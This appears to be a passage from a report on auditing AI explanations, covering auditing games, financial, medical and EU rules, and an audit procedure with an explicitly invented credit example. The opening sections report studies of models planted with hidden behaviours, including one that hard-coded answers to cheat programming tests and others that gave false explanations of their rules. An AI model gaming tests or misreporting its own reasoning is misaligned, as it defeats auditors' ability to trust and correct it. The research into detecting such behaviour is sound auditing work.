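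Sheshadri and colleagues also found that an agent can fail to use good evidence. In an audit of a model that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the answers, the autoencoder returned features about programming competitions, but the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, kept asking generic coding questions. A more capable agent might have made better use of those features.

A tool can also score poorly because of the particular version tested. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) presents a new honesty-steering tool that found 83 to 91% of the hidden behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 35 to 39% for the original. The best prompting tool found about as many on the same kinds of model (83 to 87%).

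Direct questions work well if the model answers honestly. *Pando* (2026) trained 720 models to follow hidden decision rules. Some explained their rule faithfully, some gave false explanations and some gave none. When the explanations were faithful, prompting the model worked at least as well as any method that used its internals. Auditors most need internal access when a model's explanation is missing or false, but most of the internal methods *Pando* tested failed.

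### Finding the flaw in a long list

AuditBench counts a run as successful if any of the agent's ten guesses is right, and every model has a planted behaviour. It is therefore a poor measure of false alarms, which take up much of an auditor's time in practice.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight sound models on data from stroke patients and made 24 flawed copies, for example by lowering the predicted risk for one group of patients by a fixed amount. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, without knowing which were flawed and with access only to their predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. A simple script found all 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to look for.

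The audits also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that could be checked against the model, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but very small, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something Liu and Yang could not find in the model. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on sound models.

The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it. But an auditor can't rely on the first item alone, because they don't know in advance whether the model is flawed. In 11 of the 24 runs on sound models, the first item described something that wasn't found in the model. Liu and Yang's solution is to have a program test each reported problem on the model before a person reads it.

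### Are planted defects too easy to find?

A common objection to all these experiments is that planted defects are easier to find than natural ones. The flaws Liu and Yang planted were large and of three kinds that the prompt described. GPT-6 Astra missed only one, the smallest of its kind. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its internals, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that emerged from ordinary training.

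The way a defect is planted can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the *Pando* models and found that the original training had damaged their general abilities. One could answer only "yes" or "no", even when asked for reasons, so questioning it was less useful than questioning a normal model would be. When Wang and colleagues retrained the models with a gentler method, a tool that translates internal activations into words tended to work better on those whose abilities recovered most. In AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the same 14 behaviours into the model.

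Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied natural behaviour instead. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected answers to real prompts, then edits the prompts to see what makes the behaviour disappear. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of the function `randomNum(max, min)` in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

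They then asked another AI to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions, although the same kinds of tool had helped in earlier auditing games. The tools' output often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other.

This supports the objection, but CHIVE's task also differed from an auditing game, where a tool can help by suggesting where to look. CHIVE's questions already included the behaviour and the possible cause, so the results didn't measure a tool's ability to find either.

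The main argument for planting defects is that auditors can't calculate a detection rate without knowing how many defects there were to find. CHIVE can test the causes of behaviours it has noticed, but it can't count those it missed. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a collection of deliberately flawed models but warned that results might not carry over to real settings. Both points still hold. An auditor can reduce the risk that results won't carry over by planting defects of several sizes in several ways, including some sound models in the test, and reporting the smallest defect that reviewers reliably find. If reviewers often miss a planted defect as large as the one the auditor is worried about, finding nothing in the real model is weak evidence that it is sound.

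## What do regulators and developers ask for before deployment?

Whether anyone tests a model's explanations before deployment depends largely on what a regulator or the developer requires. US credit law comes closest to requiring faithfulness, because the reasons a lender gives a refused applicant must be accurate, but the law doesn't prescribe a test for this. None of the regimes below requires developers to measure explanation drift.

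| Setting | What must be explained | Who checks | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank models | The model's design, in as much depth as its use warrants | Validators inside or outside the bank | No set test | No set test for explanations |
| US credit refusals | The principal reasons | The lender, then regulators or courts | Required, with no set test | Not required |
| US medical devices | No set explanation, though makers may add heatmaps | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | No set test | No set test for explanations |
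| EU high-risk systems | How to interpret the output, and the main elements of a decision | Often the provider itself | No set test | No set test for explanations |
| Frontier AI developers | Whatever the developer and assessor agree | Outside assessors | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |

### US banks

From 2011, American banks managed model risk under a supervisory letter called SR 11-7. In April 2026, three US regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticize a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

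Explanations come under *conceptual soundness*, the part of validation that examines a model's design, assumptions and data. Validators can assess the underlying theory of some models. For others, the guidance suggests that "interpretability measures" or comparisons with other models may be more practical. It doesn't define these measures or describe what makes one good, so a validator could claim to have used one after running SHAP once and recording the ranking.

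A stricter validator could reasonably ask whether the SHAP ranking is faithful and whether a second run would reproduce it. These questions fall under the principle of *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by objective experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. But the bank decides how far to go, according to how much it relies on the model.

Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If the need is urgent, a bank can deploy the model earlier with extra controls, such as limits on its use. Later monitoring focuses on whether the model still performs as expected when clients, data or markets change. It would probably not flag the retrained loan model from the first section, because only the reasons for that model's decisions had changed.

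The guidance covers ordinary machine learning but excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. If a bank scores applicants with boosted trees and summarises their files with a language model, the guidance therefore applies only to the boosted trees. The bank must work out suitable controls for the language model under its own risk policies.

The 2026 change also removed a more explicit expectation about explanations. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a handbook for its examiners in 2021. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, if a model's conceptual soundness was hard to evaluate, the handbook called for a judgement on whether the model's explainability suited its use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the handbook, along with 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. The gap may be temporary,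 since the three regulators also planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

Models bought from vendors are harder to check because a bank may not receive the code, data or method. The Federal Reserve still treats validation as important in these cases and lets either the bank's staff or outsiders do it. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates goes further in its standards and treats a third-party model as unfit for purpose if the bank using it doesn't fully understand it.

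### Proposals from international bodies

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues wrote their 2025 paper for the Financial Stability Institute, which advises financial supervisors. They list five limits of explainers:

- An explanation may not represent the model's actual decision.
- Small changes to the input can produce a very different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a wider population.
- There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
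- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

They also note that existing rules make explainability matter most for the models that lack it, because a model that is hard to explain tends to get a high risk rating, which brings stricter requirements.

The main proposal is that financial firms should use inherently explainable models for critical decisions, or at least sufficiently informative explainers. Because one explainer may not be enough for a complex model, supervisors might require several. Firms would set an explainability standard for each use, with higher standards where a decision affects customers or a mistake would be costly. They would also have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one.

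A model that falls only slightly short of the explainability standard could still get a waiver if it performs much better than simpler models. In return, the firm would accept safeguards such as human oversight, automatic circuit breakers and frequent stability tests, some run by third parties. For models that calculate the capital a bank must hold, supervisors could limit the types of lending covered or set a stricter minimum for the capital figure.

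These proposals address only part of the problem the paper identifies. The stability tests check whether the model's outputs stay consistent, so a model could pass them even if its explanations changed between versions. Requiring several explainers doesn't establish faithfulness. Since explainers often disagree, a firm with five explanations might present the most convenient one.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also point out that rules about changing a model are hard to apply to AI, because it is unclear what counts as a change. Some models update automatically as new data arrive. If an update doesn't count as a change, nobody will have a reason to compare the model's explanations before and after it.

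The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, consulted on similar recommendations in June 2026. The consultation version of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) advises firms not to rely too much on one explainer and, where appropriate, to combine two or more, which it calls triangulation. It warns that correlated features can affect explanations and that some explainers depend on models of their own.

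Triangulation works best when the explainers have different weaknesses. Agreement between closely related methods, such as LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, is weaker evidence than agreement between methods with little in common.

Where explainability is limited, the Financial Stability Board recommends compensating controls, including stress tests, comparison with a rival model, tighter limits on use and more human oversight. If these don't reduce the risk enough, the firm should consider a more explainable model even if it performs worse. In one of the consultation's case studies, a large bank tested a machine-learning model for its trading business and found that it didn't consistently beat the existing non-AI model. The new model was also harder to assess, and the bank kept the old one.

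The consultation's separate practice on performance covers stability. Here too, stability refers to a model's outputs, such as whether the same question gets different answers on different days. Under this practice, firms should preferably set thresholds before they see the results. The consultation doesn't extend this rule to explanations, though it would be sensible for them as well.

The final version appeared on 15 October 2026. It has 12 voluntary practices and keeps the one on explainability, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The revisions added material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers.

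Supervisors may eventually be able to check explanations themselves. The Financial Stability Board describes Project Noor, in which the Bank for International Settlements is working with authorities in Hong Kong, the UK and Saudi Arabia. They aim to build a prototype that lets supervisors examine a bank's model with their own explainers instead of relying on the bank's explanation.

### What a refused borrower must be told

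An *adverse action notice* is the letter a US lender must send when it refuses credit or makes certain unfavourable changes to an existing account. The notice must state the principal reasons for the decision. The requirement dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the detailed rules.

Shanklin and colleagues note that, under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and can't leave out a factor that was a principal reason. They read this as requiring explanations to be faithful to the model. An explanation that merely sounds sensible would not meet this requirement, nor would one computed from an older version of the model if the reasons had since changed.

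The commentary is much less specific about how to find the reasons. A lender doesn't have to use a particular method, or explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the two examples the commentary gives, the lender looks for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B, stated in 2022 that the duty to give accurate reasons applied in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that statement in 2025, along with other guidance. A 2026 rule then removed the effects test, under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects. Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty to send notices and the commentary on accurate reasons remain.

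Regulation B doesn't require the reasons for a credit denial to stay the same when a model is retrained. If a lender denies the same applicant for a different reason under the new version, both notices can be accurate. Differences caused by noise in the explainer are harder to defend. If the lender defines the principal reasons by exact SHAP scores, and two SHAP runs on one model give different top reasons for the same applicant, at least one run has failed to find the principal reasons.

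### A bank's procedure for choosing the reasons

To see how far the law settles these questions, Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed and the company later tried to patent. It has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that an applicant would understand. For example, several measures of past borrowing might become "credit history".
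2. Choose a reference profile of someone the model would approve.
3. Divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors, using a version of the Shapley value called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

B-Shap compares the applicant with one reference profile rather than a random background sample, so an exact calculation gives the same answer every time. This removes the explainer noise that Hwang and colleagues found in ordinary SHAP, although retraining the model can still change the reasons. With ten factors, the exact calculation needs at most 1,024 model evaluations.

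The procedure lets the lender choose the reference. Suppose an applicant has a two-year credit history and uses 80% of their available credit. In a simple model, each missing year of history adds 0.1 to the risk score, and each extra percentage point of credit use adds 0.02.

| Reference | History | Credit use | Points for history | Points for credit use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who only just qualified | 3 years | 50% | 0.1 | 0.6 |
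| Someone with a very good record | 15 years | 20% | 1.3 | 1.2 |

Credit use is the top reason when the applicant is compared with the first reference, and credit history is the top reason when the applicant is compared with the second. Both calculations describe the model correctly, but the applicant can reduce credit use within months and can't acquire thirteen years of credit history in that time.

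Shanklin and colleagues argue that the legal context favours a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, so the comparison should be with someone who qualified. One of the commentary's example methods makes this comparison, which also helps applicants see where they fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows a reference near the threshold, but the researchers' own illustration used a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

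This is a good argument for preferring one reference, but it doesn't make the others unlawful. The commentary's second example compares the applicant with the average for all applicants, including those who were refused, so a lender who chose that average could cite the commentary too.

### When two factors act together

The law is less helpful when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. A past missed payment adds 3 by itself, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The scores are in log-odds, a scale on which these effects add up.

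| Factor | B-Shap share | Fall in risk score if corrected alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payment | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B-Shap splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payment and the inquiries, even though correcting either of the other factors would help more. If the applicant is 3.5 points over the limit for approval, correcting the credit use figure alone would be enough, but correcting either listed factor alone would not. If the credit use figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

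The split is defensible because crediting the full 4 points to both factors would count the same effect twice, and B-Shap's shares add up to the whole difference between the applicant and the reference. This supports the bank's ranking if "principal reasons" means the factors responsible for the largest shares of that difference. But Regulation B doesn't define the term that way, and the notice doesn't report the shares.

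Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also has a problem. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes it to neither. This happens with features a and b in the three-feature model. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that the bank's ranking sometimes conflicts with the purpose of helping applicants, but they do not supply a rule to replace it.

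They also show that the bank's chosen reasons always score highest on one version of faithfulness correlation, so the bank would pass that test by construction. An examiner would learn more by asking the bank to justify its reference profile and its treatment of interactions, then recalculating some notices using alternatives to both.

### A scorecard for medical explanations

The FDA reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Lago and colleagues at the agency propose reporting an explainer's quality on a scorecard with the four criteria below. Their framework is a research proposal, not an official requirement. They demonstrated the first three criteria on heatmaps from a model that finds lesions in mammograms.

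| Criterion | How to measure it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency, or stability under small changes to the input | Compare heatmaps before and after a small change, using SSIM, IoU or the average squared difference between pixels | Changed the radiation dose and rotated the image |
| Plausibility | Measure overlap with an expert's annotation | Compared the heatmap with the known position of the lesion |
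| Fidelity, or faithfulness | Randomise the model's parameters, remove important features, or test the explainer on a transparent model | Randomised layers of the model and masked the most highlighted region |
| Usefulness | Compare doctors' accuracy or speed with and without the explanation | Not tested |

The demonstration used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with one lesion. The model had trained on lesions with a 7 mm radius and separated cases perfectly on the type of breast tissue used in training, so Lago and colleagues made the task harder by testing it on 5 mm lesions.

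The researchers compared two explainers. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network to see how much each contributes to the prediction. Eigen CAM finds the main patterns in the network's feature maps. The heatmaps changed noticeably with the radiation dose and the rotation, even though the model's accuracy stayed steady. Ablation CAM's heatmaps matched the lesions better than Eigen CAM's and changed more when the researchers disturbed the model.

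The fidelity test is partly doubtful. The researchers masked the region that a heatmap highlighted most and ran the model again. They show two cases in which the prediction didn't change, and interpret a large change in the heatmap as high fidelity and a small change as low fidelity. Under a removal test, both cases would count against the original heatmap, because the model reached the same answer without the region that supposedly mattered. The heatmap may have changed only because the explainer could no longer highlight a masked area.

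Usefulness is the most expensive criterion to measure because it needs medical professionals. Lago and colleagues give a good reason for including it, citing a study in which people who saw a more elaborate explanation took 140% longer to answer questions. Ordinary heatmaps didn't slow them down, and an interactive version of the elaborate explanation made them faster and more accurate.

The framework sets no pass marks. Developers would have to justify a threshold for each application, and some applications may need consistency more than fidelity. This flexibility is sensible because scores vary so much between datasets and metrics, but a developer could choose a threshold that its product already meets.

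### When a cleared device changes

The scorecard also records an explainer's assumptions, and Lago and colleagues give "the presence of a stable underlying model" as an example. Many developers want to keep improving their models after FDA review, so that assumption may not hold.

A developer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the FDA along with an AI device. The plan describes the intended changes to the device, the method for making and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024.

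The guidance focuses on whether the changed device remains safe and effective, and doesn't limit how much the model's explanations can change. For example, a plan might let a developer retrain a chest X-ray model as long as its accuracy stays above 94%. The new version could pass even if its heatmaps had moved as much as those in Elangovan and Ting's study.

One proposal is for the submission to specify a fixed explainer and its settings, such as the network layer it explains. The scorecard already has a place for the explainer's name and software. This would stop a developer from switching to a more flattering explainer after an update, and it would make heatmaps from different versions comparable. The heatmaps could still change when the model does, so the plan would also need a probe set and a rule for how much drift should trigger a review.

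### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act places its main duties on *high-risk* systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Three parts of the Act concern explanations.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users, such as banks, to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must include information that helps to explain the output, where applicable. The provider must also prepare technical documentation that covers the system's general logic, main design choices, test results and any planned changes. The documentation must also include an assessment of the technical measures users need to interpret the output.

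Under Article 86, someone who suffers a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system can, in most cases, ask the organisation that made the decision for a "clear and meaningful" explanation. It must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A feature attribution can supply only part of this. It may show that income lowered an applicant's score, but not whether a loan officer looked at anything besides the score.

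The Act arguably requires faithfulness implicitly, since a false explanation is hard to call meaningful, but it specifies no test for it. The accuracy and robustness measures required in the documentation describe the system, not its explanations. Providers of credit-scoring systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so no outside body has to examine the explanations before the system goes into use.

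According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Technical standards could eventually specify how to test an explanation. A provider that follows a standard formally recognised under the Act is presumed to have met the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline for this work, and the European Commission gave the lack of standards as a main reason for proposing the delay. Until a recognised standard covers explanations, providers will have to choose their own measures and defend them.

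### Outside assessors at AI developers

Developers of the most capable language models have begun to give outsiders more access than any of these rules require. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports themselves. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

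OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

If the agreement covers a model's internals and its earlier versions, an assessor inside the company might be able to run checks that an outsider can't, such as randomising the model's parameters or comparing its neurons at two checkpoints.

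Explanations are probably within scope for at least some of this work, since Goodfire specialises in interpretability. But an assessor with access doesn't have to test whether an explanation is faithful, or whether it still holds after the next round of training. The agreements are also voluntary, and the developer helps decide what they cover. An auditor relying on an assessor's report should therefore check which model version the assessor examined, whether they could study its internals, and what the developer removed before publication.

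## How would an auditor run these checks?

The checks an auditor can run depend first on what they have access to. An auditor who has the model's weights can randomise them and see whether the explanations change, but one who has only decision letters can do little more than compare the letters with each other.

### Auditing from answers and explanations alone

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) shows how much can be proved from a collection of letters. Suppose many applicants pool their letters from one lender. They know each person's data, decision and explanation, but they can't look inside the model or choose which cases it is given.

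A local explanation in this framework has two parts: a region $R_x$ around the applicant, and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the model inside that region. An example is "the model refuses people who earn under €30,000 and have held their job for less than a year". Other applicants in the same region can test the rule, because any who were approved are exceptions to it. The *local loss* $L(E,f,x)$ is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree. The auditors choose a level $\gamma$ at which this loss becomes unacceptable, and try to estimate the share of explanations that reach it:

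$$L_\gamma(E,f) = \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\bigl[L(E,f,x) \ge \gamma\bigr]$$

Here $E$ is the explainer, $f$ is the model and $\mu$ is the population of applicants.

These checks are difficult if the regions are tiny. *Locality*, written $\lambda$, is the share of the population inside the smallest region the explainer uses. If $\lambda$ is 0.001, an auditor needs on average 1,000 letters to find one person who can test that region's rule, and about 20,000 to find 20.

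Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no clever pooling method avoids this in general. For any auditing method, there are a model and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time when the number of letters $n$ satisfies

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger of two error tolerances and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small tolerances, the number of letters needed therefore grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of letters proportional to $1/\lambda$, apart from logarithms and the tolerances, so the rate can't be much worse than that.

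The bound is severe when there are many features. In their example, the data lie on three thin nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the other. Suppose an auditor explains a point on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies inside a ball. Either the rule gets at least a sixth of the cases in the ball wrong, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. That limit is one case in nine with three features, and one in 1.2 billion with 20.

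Real credit data don't lie on nested spheres, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect some explanations of tabular data to be auditable, such as those from Anchors, which deliberately searches for large regions. They are much more pessimistic about images, because hardly any other natural photograph would fall inside an explanation's region. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) adds theoretical support for their negative result.

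The theorem doesn't cover SHAP, which has no obvious region or local rule, and it assumes that cases arrive at random. An auditor who can submit invented applicants can put a thousand of them inside one region and test the rule there, as long as the applicants are realistic. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against relying on pooled letters, but a weaker one against query access. Passing the test doesn't make an explanation trustworthy, because a rule can match the model in its region and still mislead the applicant.

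### What more access adds

| Access | What the auditor can add |
|---|---|
| Queries with the auditor's own inputs | Removal tests, and repeated runs of SHAP or LIME |
| Weights | Gradient explainers, parameter randomisation, and a fixed copy to test |
| Saved checkpoints | Explanation drift within the training run |
| Training code and data | A check of which settings and seeds the developer used, and whether training is random |
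| The right to retrain, with enough computing power | Variation between equally accurate models |

An auditor who can only query a model relies on the developer to report its answers honestly. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer who sometimes answered a query with a small classifier's response to a different input. They trained detectors to spot these swaps and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors given only the classifier's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the classifier's raw output score raised the detectors' scores by 0.08 on average. The last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

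Other tasks need less access. When Goyal and colleagues estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, more queries and a larger detector helped more than access to hidden layers did. In one comparison from *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), a fairness audit needed an average of 191 queries with decisions only, 94 with scores and 77 with logits (scores before the final conversion to probabilities). An auditor who can't get the weights should at least ask for scores. Neither study tested explanations, so these results are only a rough guide to how much access an explanation audit needs.

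### A procedure in nine steps

The auditor should finish the first three steps before seeing any results.

1. Write down the claim that the explanation must support, the model version it concerns and who will rely on it.
2. Fix the explainer, its software version, reference cases, number of samples and seeds. Choose the similarity measure and the faithfulness test too.
3. Choose a probe set that includes the decisions that matter most, and keep a second set sealed.
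4. Measure the noise floor by repeating the explainer on the unchanged model, and calculate the chance level.
5. Test faithfulness, with random attributions as a control.
6. If experts have outlined the relevant regions, test localisation and include edge and centre maps as controls.
7. Compare the model with its earlier checkpoints and with retrained versions.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 with a second explainer.
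9. Report every result and state what will trigger a retest.

For the second step, the entry should cover every part of a faithfulness specification as Shanklin and colleagues define it, including the values that replace a removed feature. An entry such as "we will measure comprehensiveness" is too vague.

The probe set must be large enough to expose occasional problems. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical provider who claims to report whichever explanation changes the fewest features, but avoids explanations that change sex, relationship or marital status. The reported explanations all fitted the stated rule for the first ten test cases from a census dataset, but eight of the first 100 did not. If 8% of cases reveal a problem, ten randomly chosen cases will miss it 43% of the time,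 and 50 will miss it less than 2% of the time.

Noise may be a small part of the variation. Caraker and colleagues explained one neural network 20 times with different random background cases for SHAP. With 50 background cases, 11% of feature pairs changed order in more than a tenth of the runs. With 200, the figure fell to 4% but the runs took four times as much computation. Across 20 separately trained networks, the figure was 87%.

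Retraining with new seeds can make explanations look more stable than they are if the seed has no effect. When Caraker and colleagues turned off XGBoost's random sampling of rows and columns, all 50 seeds produced identical rankings. An auditor who tried five seeds on that model would measure perfect stability. Varying the training rows instead avoids this problem. With 50 random samples of 80% of the rows, 45 feature pairs were unstable, compared with 67 when they kept the rows fixed and varied XGBoost's own sampling.

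The second explainer matters because two explainers can rank the same models in opposite orders of stability. Elangovan and Ting ask for methods with different mathematical foundations. The auditor should check whether both explainers lead to the same verdict on the claim, even if they name different features. The auditor also needs a separate noise floor for each explainer.

### An invented credit model

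This example and its measurements are invented. A lender's credit model uses 20 features. For each refusal, the lender records the five features with the largest SHAP scores towards refusal, in no particular order. The auditor has the model's weights, its training code and permission to retrain it, and chooses a probe set of 500 refused applicants. The auditor retrains the model four times, each with a new random seed. Together with the deployed model, this gives five models of about equal accuracy, which form ten pairs.

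| Comparison | Average top-5 overlap |
|---|---|
| Repeated SHAP runs on the deployed model | 0.95 |
| Models trained with different seeds | 0.60 |
| Two random sets of five features | 0.15 |

The auditor would see an overlap of 0.95 if 85% of comparisons gave identical sets and the rest differed by one feature. An overlap of 0.60 could mean that one of the five features changed in 72% of comparisons and two changed in the other 28%. Explanations from different seeds overlap far more than they would by chance, but retraining changes the reasons much more than the explainer's noise does.

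For the faithfulness test, the auditor replaces each applicant's five recorded features with the values of someone who only just qualified. This turns 84% of refusals into approvals, compared with 11% for five random features. This suggests that the five features mattered as a set, but it doesn't show that each one did. The auditor skips the localisation test because there are no outlines to compare with.

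The auditor also sorts the 20 features into eight groups, such as income, existing debt and payment history. The top three groups have an average overlap of 0.90 between seeds, against 0.26 by chance. LIME, the second explainer, has a lower top-5 overlap than the first, both between repeated runs (0.80) and between seeds (0.50). With LIME too, retraining the model changes the reasons more than rerunning the explainer does.

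The lender asks the auditor to approve five claims.

| Lender's claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Running SHAP again on this model gives nearly the same five features | Approve | The overlap is 0.95 |
| The recorded features explain why the model refused the applicant | Narrow to the five as a set, in this version | The test replaced all five together in one model |
| The recorded features show what the lender's models rely on | Narrow to the top groups of features | Groups are fairly consistent between seeds, but single features are not |
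| The applicant's five features will stay the same after routine retraining | Refuse | The overlap is only 0.60 |
| Fewer than 10% of retrained models would change the top reason | Refuse | Five models are too few to show this |

The last claim would fail even if all five models had the same top reason. If 10% of possible models had a different one, a sample of five would include none of them 59% of the time. The auditor would need 29 models with the same top reason to reduce that chance below 5%.

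An auditor can reject a claim about a model's explanations without rejecting the model. The lender could still deploy it, on the condition that each letter uses an explanation from the version that made the decision.

An average of 0.60 could also result from one unusual model. If four models overlapped with each other at 0.80 and the fifth overlapped with each of them at only 0.30, the average over the ten pairs would still be 0.60. If the fifth were the deployed model, the lender would be using the model with the least typical explanations. The auditor should therefore report all ten values.

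### Where should the cut-off go?

No cut-off is generally accepted, partly because the same score can mean different things. A top-5 overlap of 0.70 would be far above chance for this lender's 20 features, but slightly below chance for a model with six. The score also depends on the similarity measure, the explainer and the dataset, and the harm from a wrong explanation depends on its use. A developer may lose an afternoon debugging with a changed heatmap, while an applicant may spend a year fixing the wrong problem because of a changed reason in a refusal letter.

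One response is to calibrate the cut-offs on data. Alshanti, in *Reliability-Oriented Evaluation of Explanation Signals under Real and Synthetic Stress Tests*, proposed such a gate in a 2026 preprint. It ranks features by their importance to a whole model, using logistic regression and random forests, and accepts a ranking only if it passes all three of these tests:

- Stability is the average rank correlation between the rankings from repeated training runs and the ranking from the first run.
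- Sensitivity compares the importance scores before and after a disturbance to the test data. If $E$ is the relative change, the score is $1/(1+E)$, so a higher score means less change.
- Agreement is the overlap between the top five features of the two types of model.

The cut-offs are quantiles of the observed scores. Alshanti tried the gate on a dataset of 178 wines, with 20 seeds for each model type, and repeated the test on a second split.

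| | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before the gate | 18 of 40 (45%) | 14 of 40 (35%) |
| Runs accepted, or coverage | 7 (17.5%) | 15 (37.5%) |
| Errors among accepted runs | 0 (0%) | 1 (6.7%) |
| 95% interval for the error rate after the gate | 0–35% | 1–30% |
| Runs without errors that the gate rejected | 15 of 22 | 12 of 26 |

The gate removed nearly all the errors, but it also rejected about two-thirds of the good runs on the first split and nearly half on the second. It accepted so few runs that the true error rate could still be about 30%. The improvement on the first split is unlikely to be luck alone, since seven runs picked at random would all have been error-free only about 1% of the time. But both splits come from one small dataset.

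The agreement test is also questionable. On a breast cancer dataset, both types of model separated the classes very well, but their top five features overlapped by only 0.17 on average, compared with about 0.10 by chance. On synthetic data with a planted spurious correlation, their top five features were identical. A strict cut-off on agreement would therefore reject two good models that work differently and accept two models that make the same mistake.

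As written, Alshanti's algorithm produces one stability value for each model type and one agreement value for each dataset. Only sensitivity can therefore distinguish runs of the same model type, so the results don't show that all three tests contributed.

An auditor can try a range of cut-offs instead of relying on one arbitrary number. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) looks for a range of cut-offs over which a metric's score stays level and reports how wide that range is. Stradiotti and colleagues tested their rejector at 25 rejection rates, which lets readers see the whole trade-off between quality and coverage.

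A cut-off that comes from the claim is even better. If the lender promises that at most one applicant in 20 will get a different top reason after retraining, the auditor can measure that share directly, with an interval for its uncertainty, and doesn't need an average overlap.

### What the checks cost

These checks take little computing time for small tabular models. Caraker and colleagues ran their stability workflow on simulated data with 500 features in under two and a half minutes. Their breast cancer experiment, with 50 XGBoost models, took less than ten minutes on one processor core.

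The recommended procedure is to start with one model and train more only if needed. The first check counts how often the model's trees split on each of two correlated features. If the counts are close, the auditor trains five models, then 25 if the order of the features is still uncertain. On the breast cancer data, the first check flagged 49 pairs, and 46 of them were unstable. But it missed 73% of the unstable pairs, so passing this check is weak evidence that a pair is stable.

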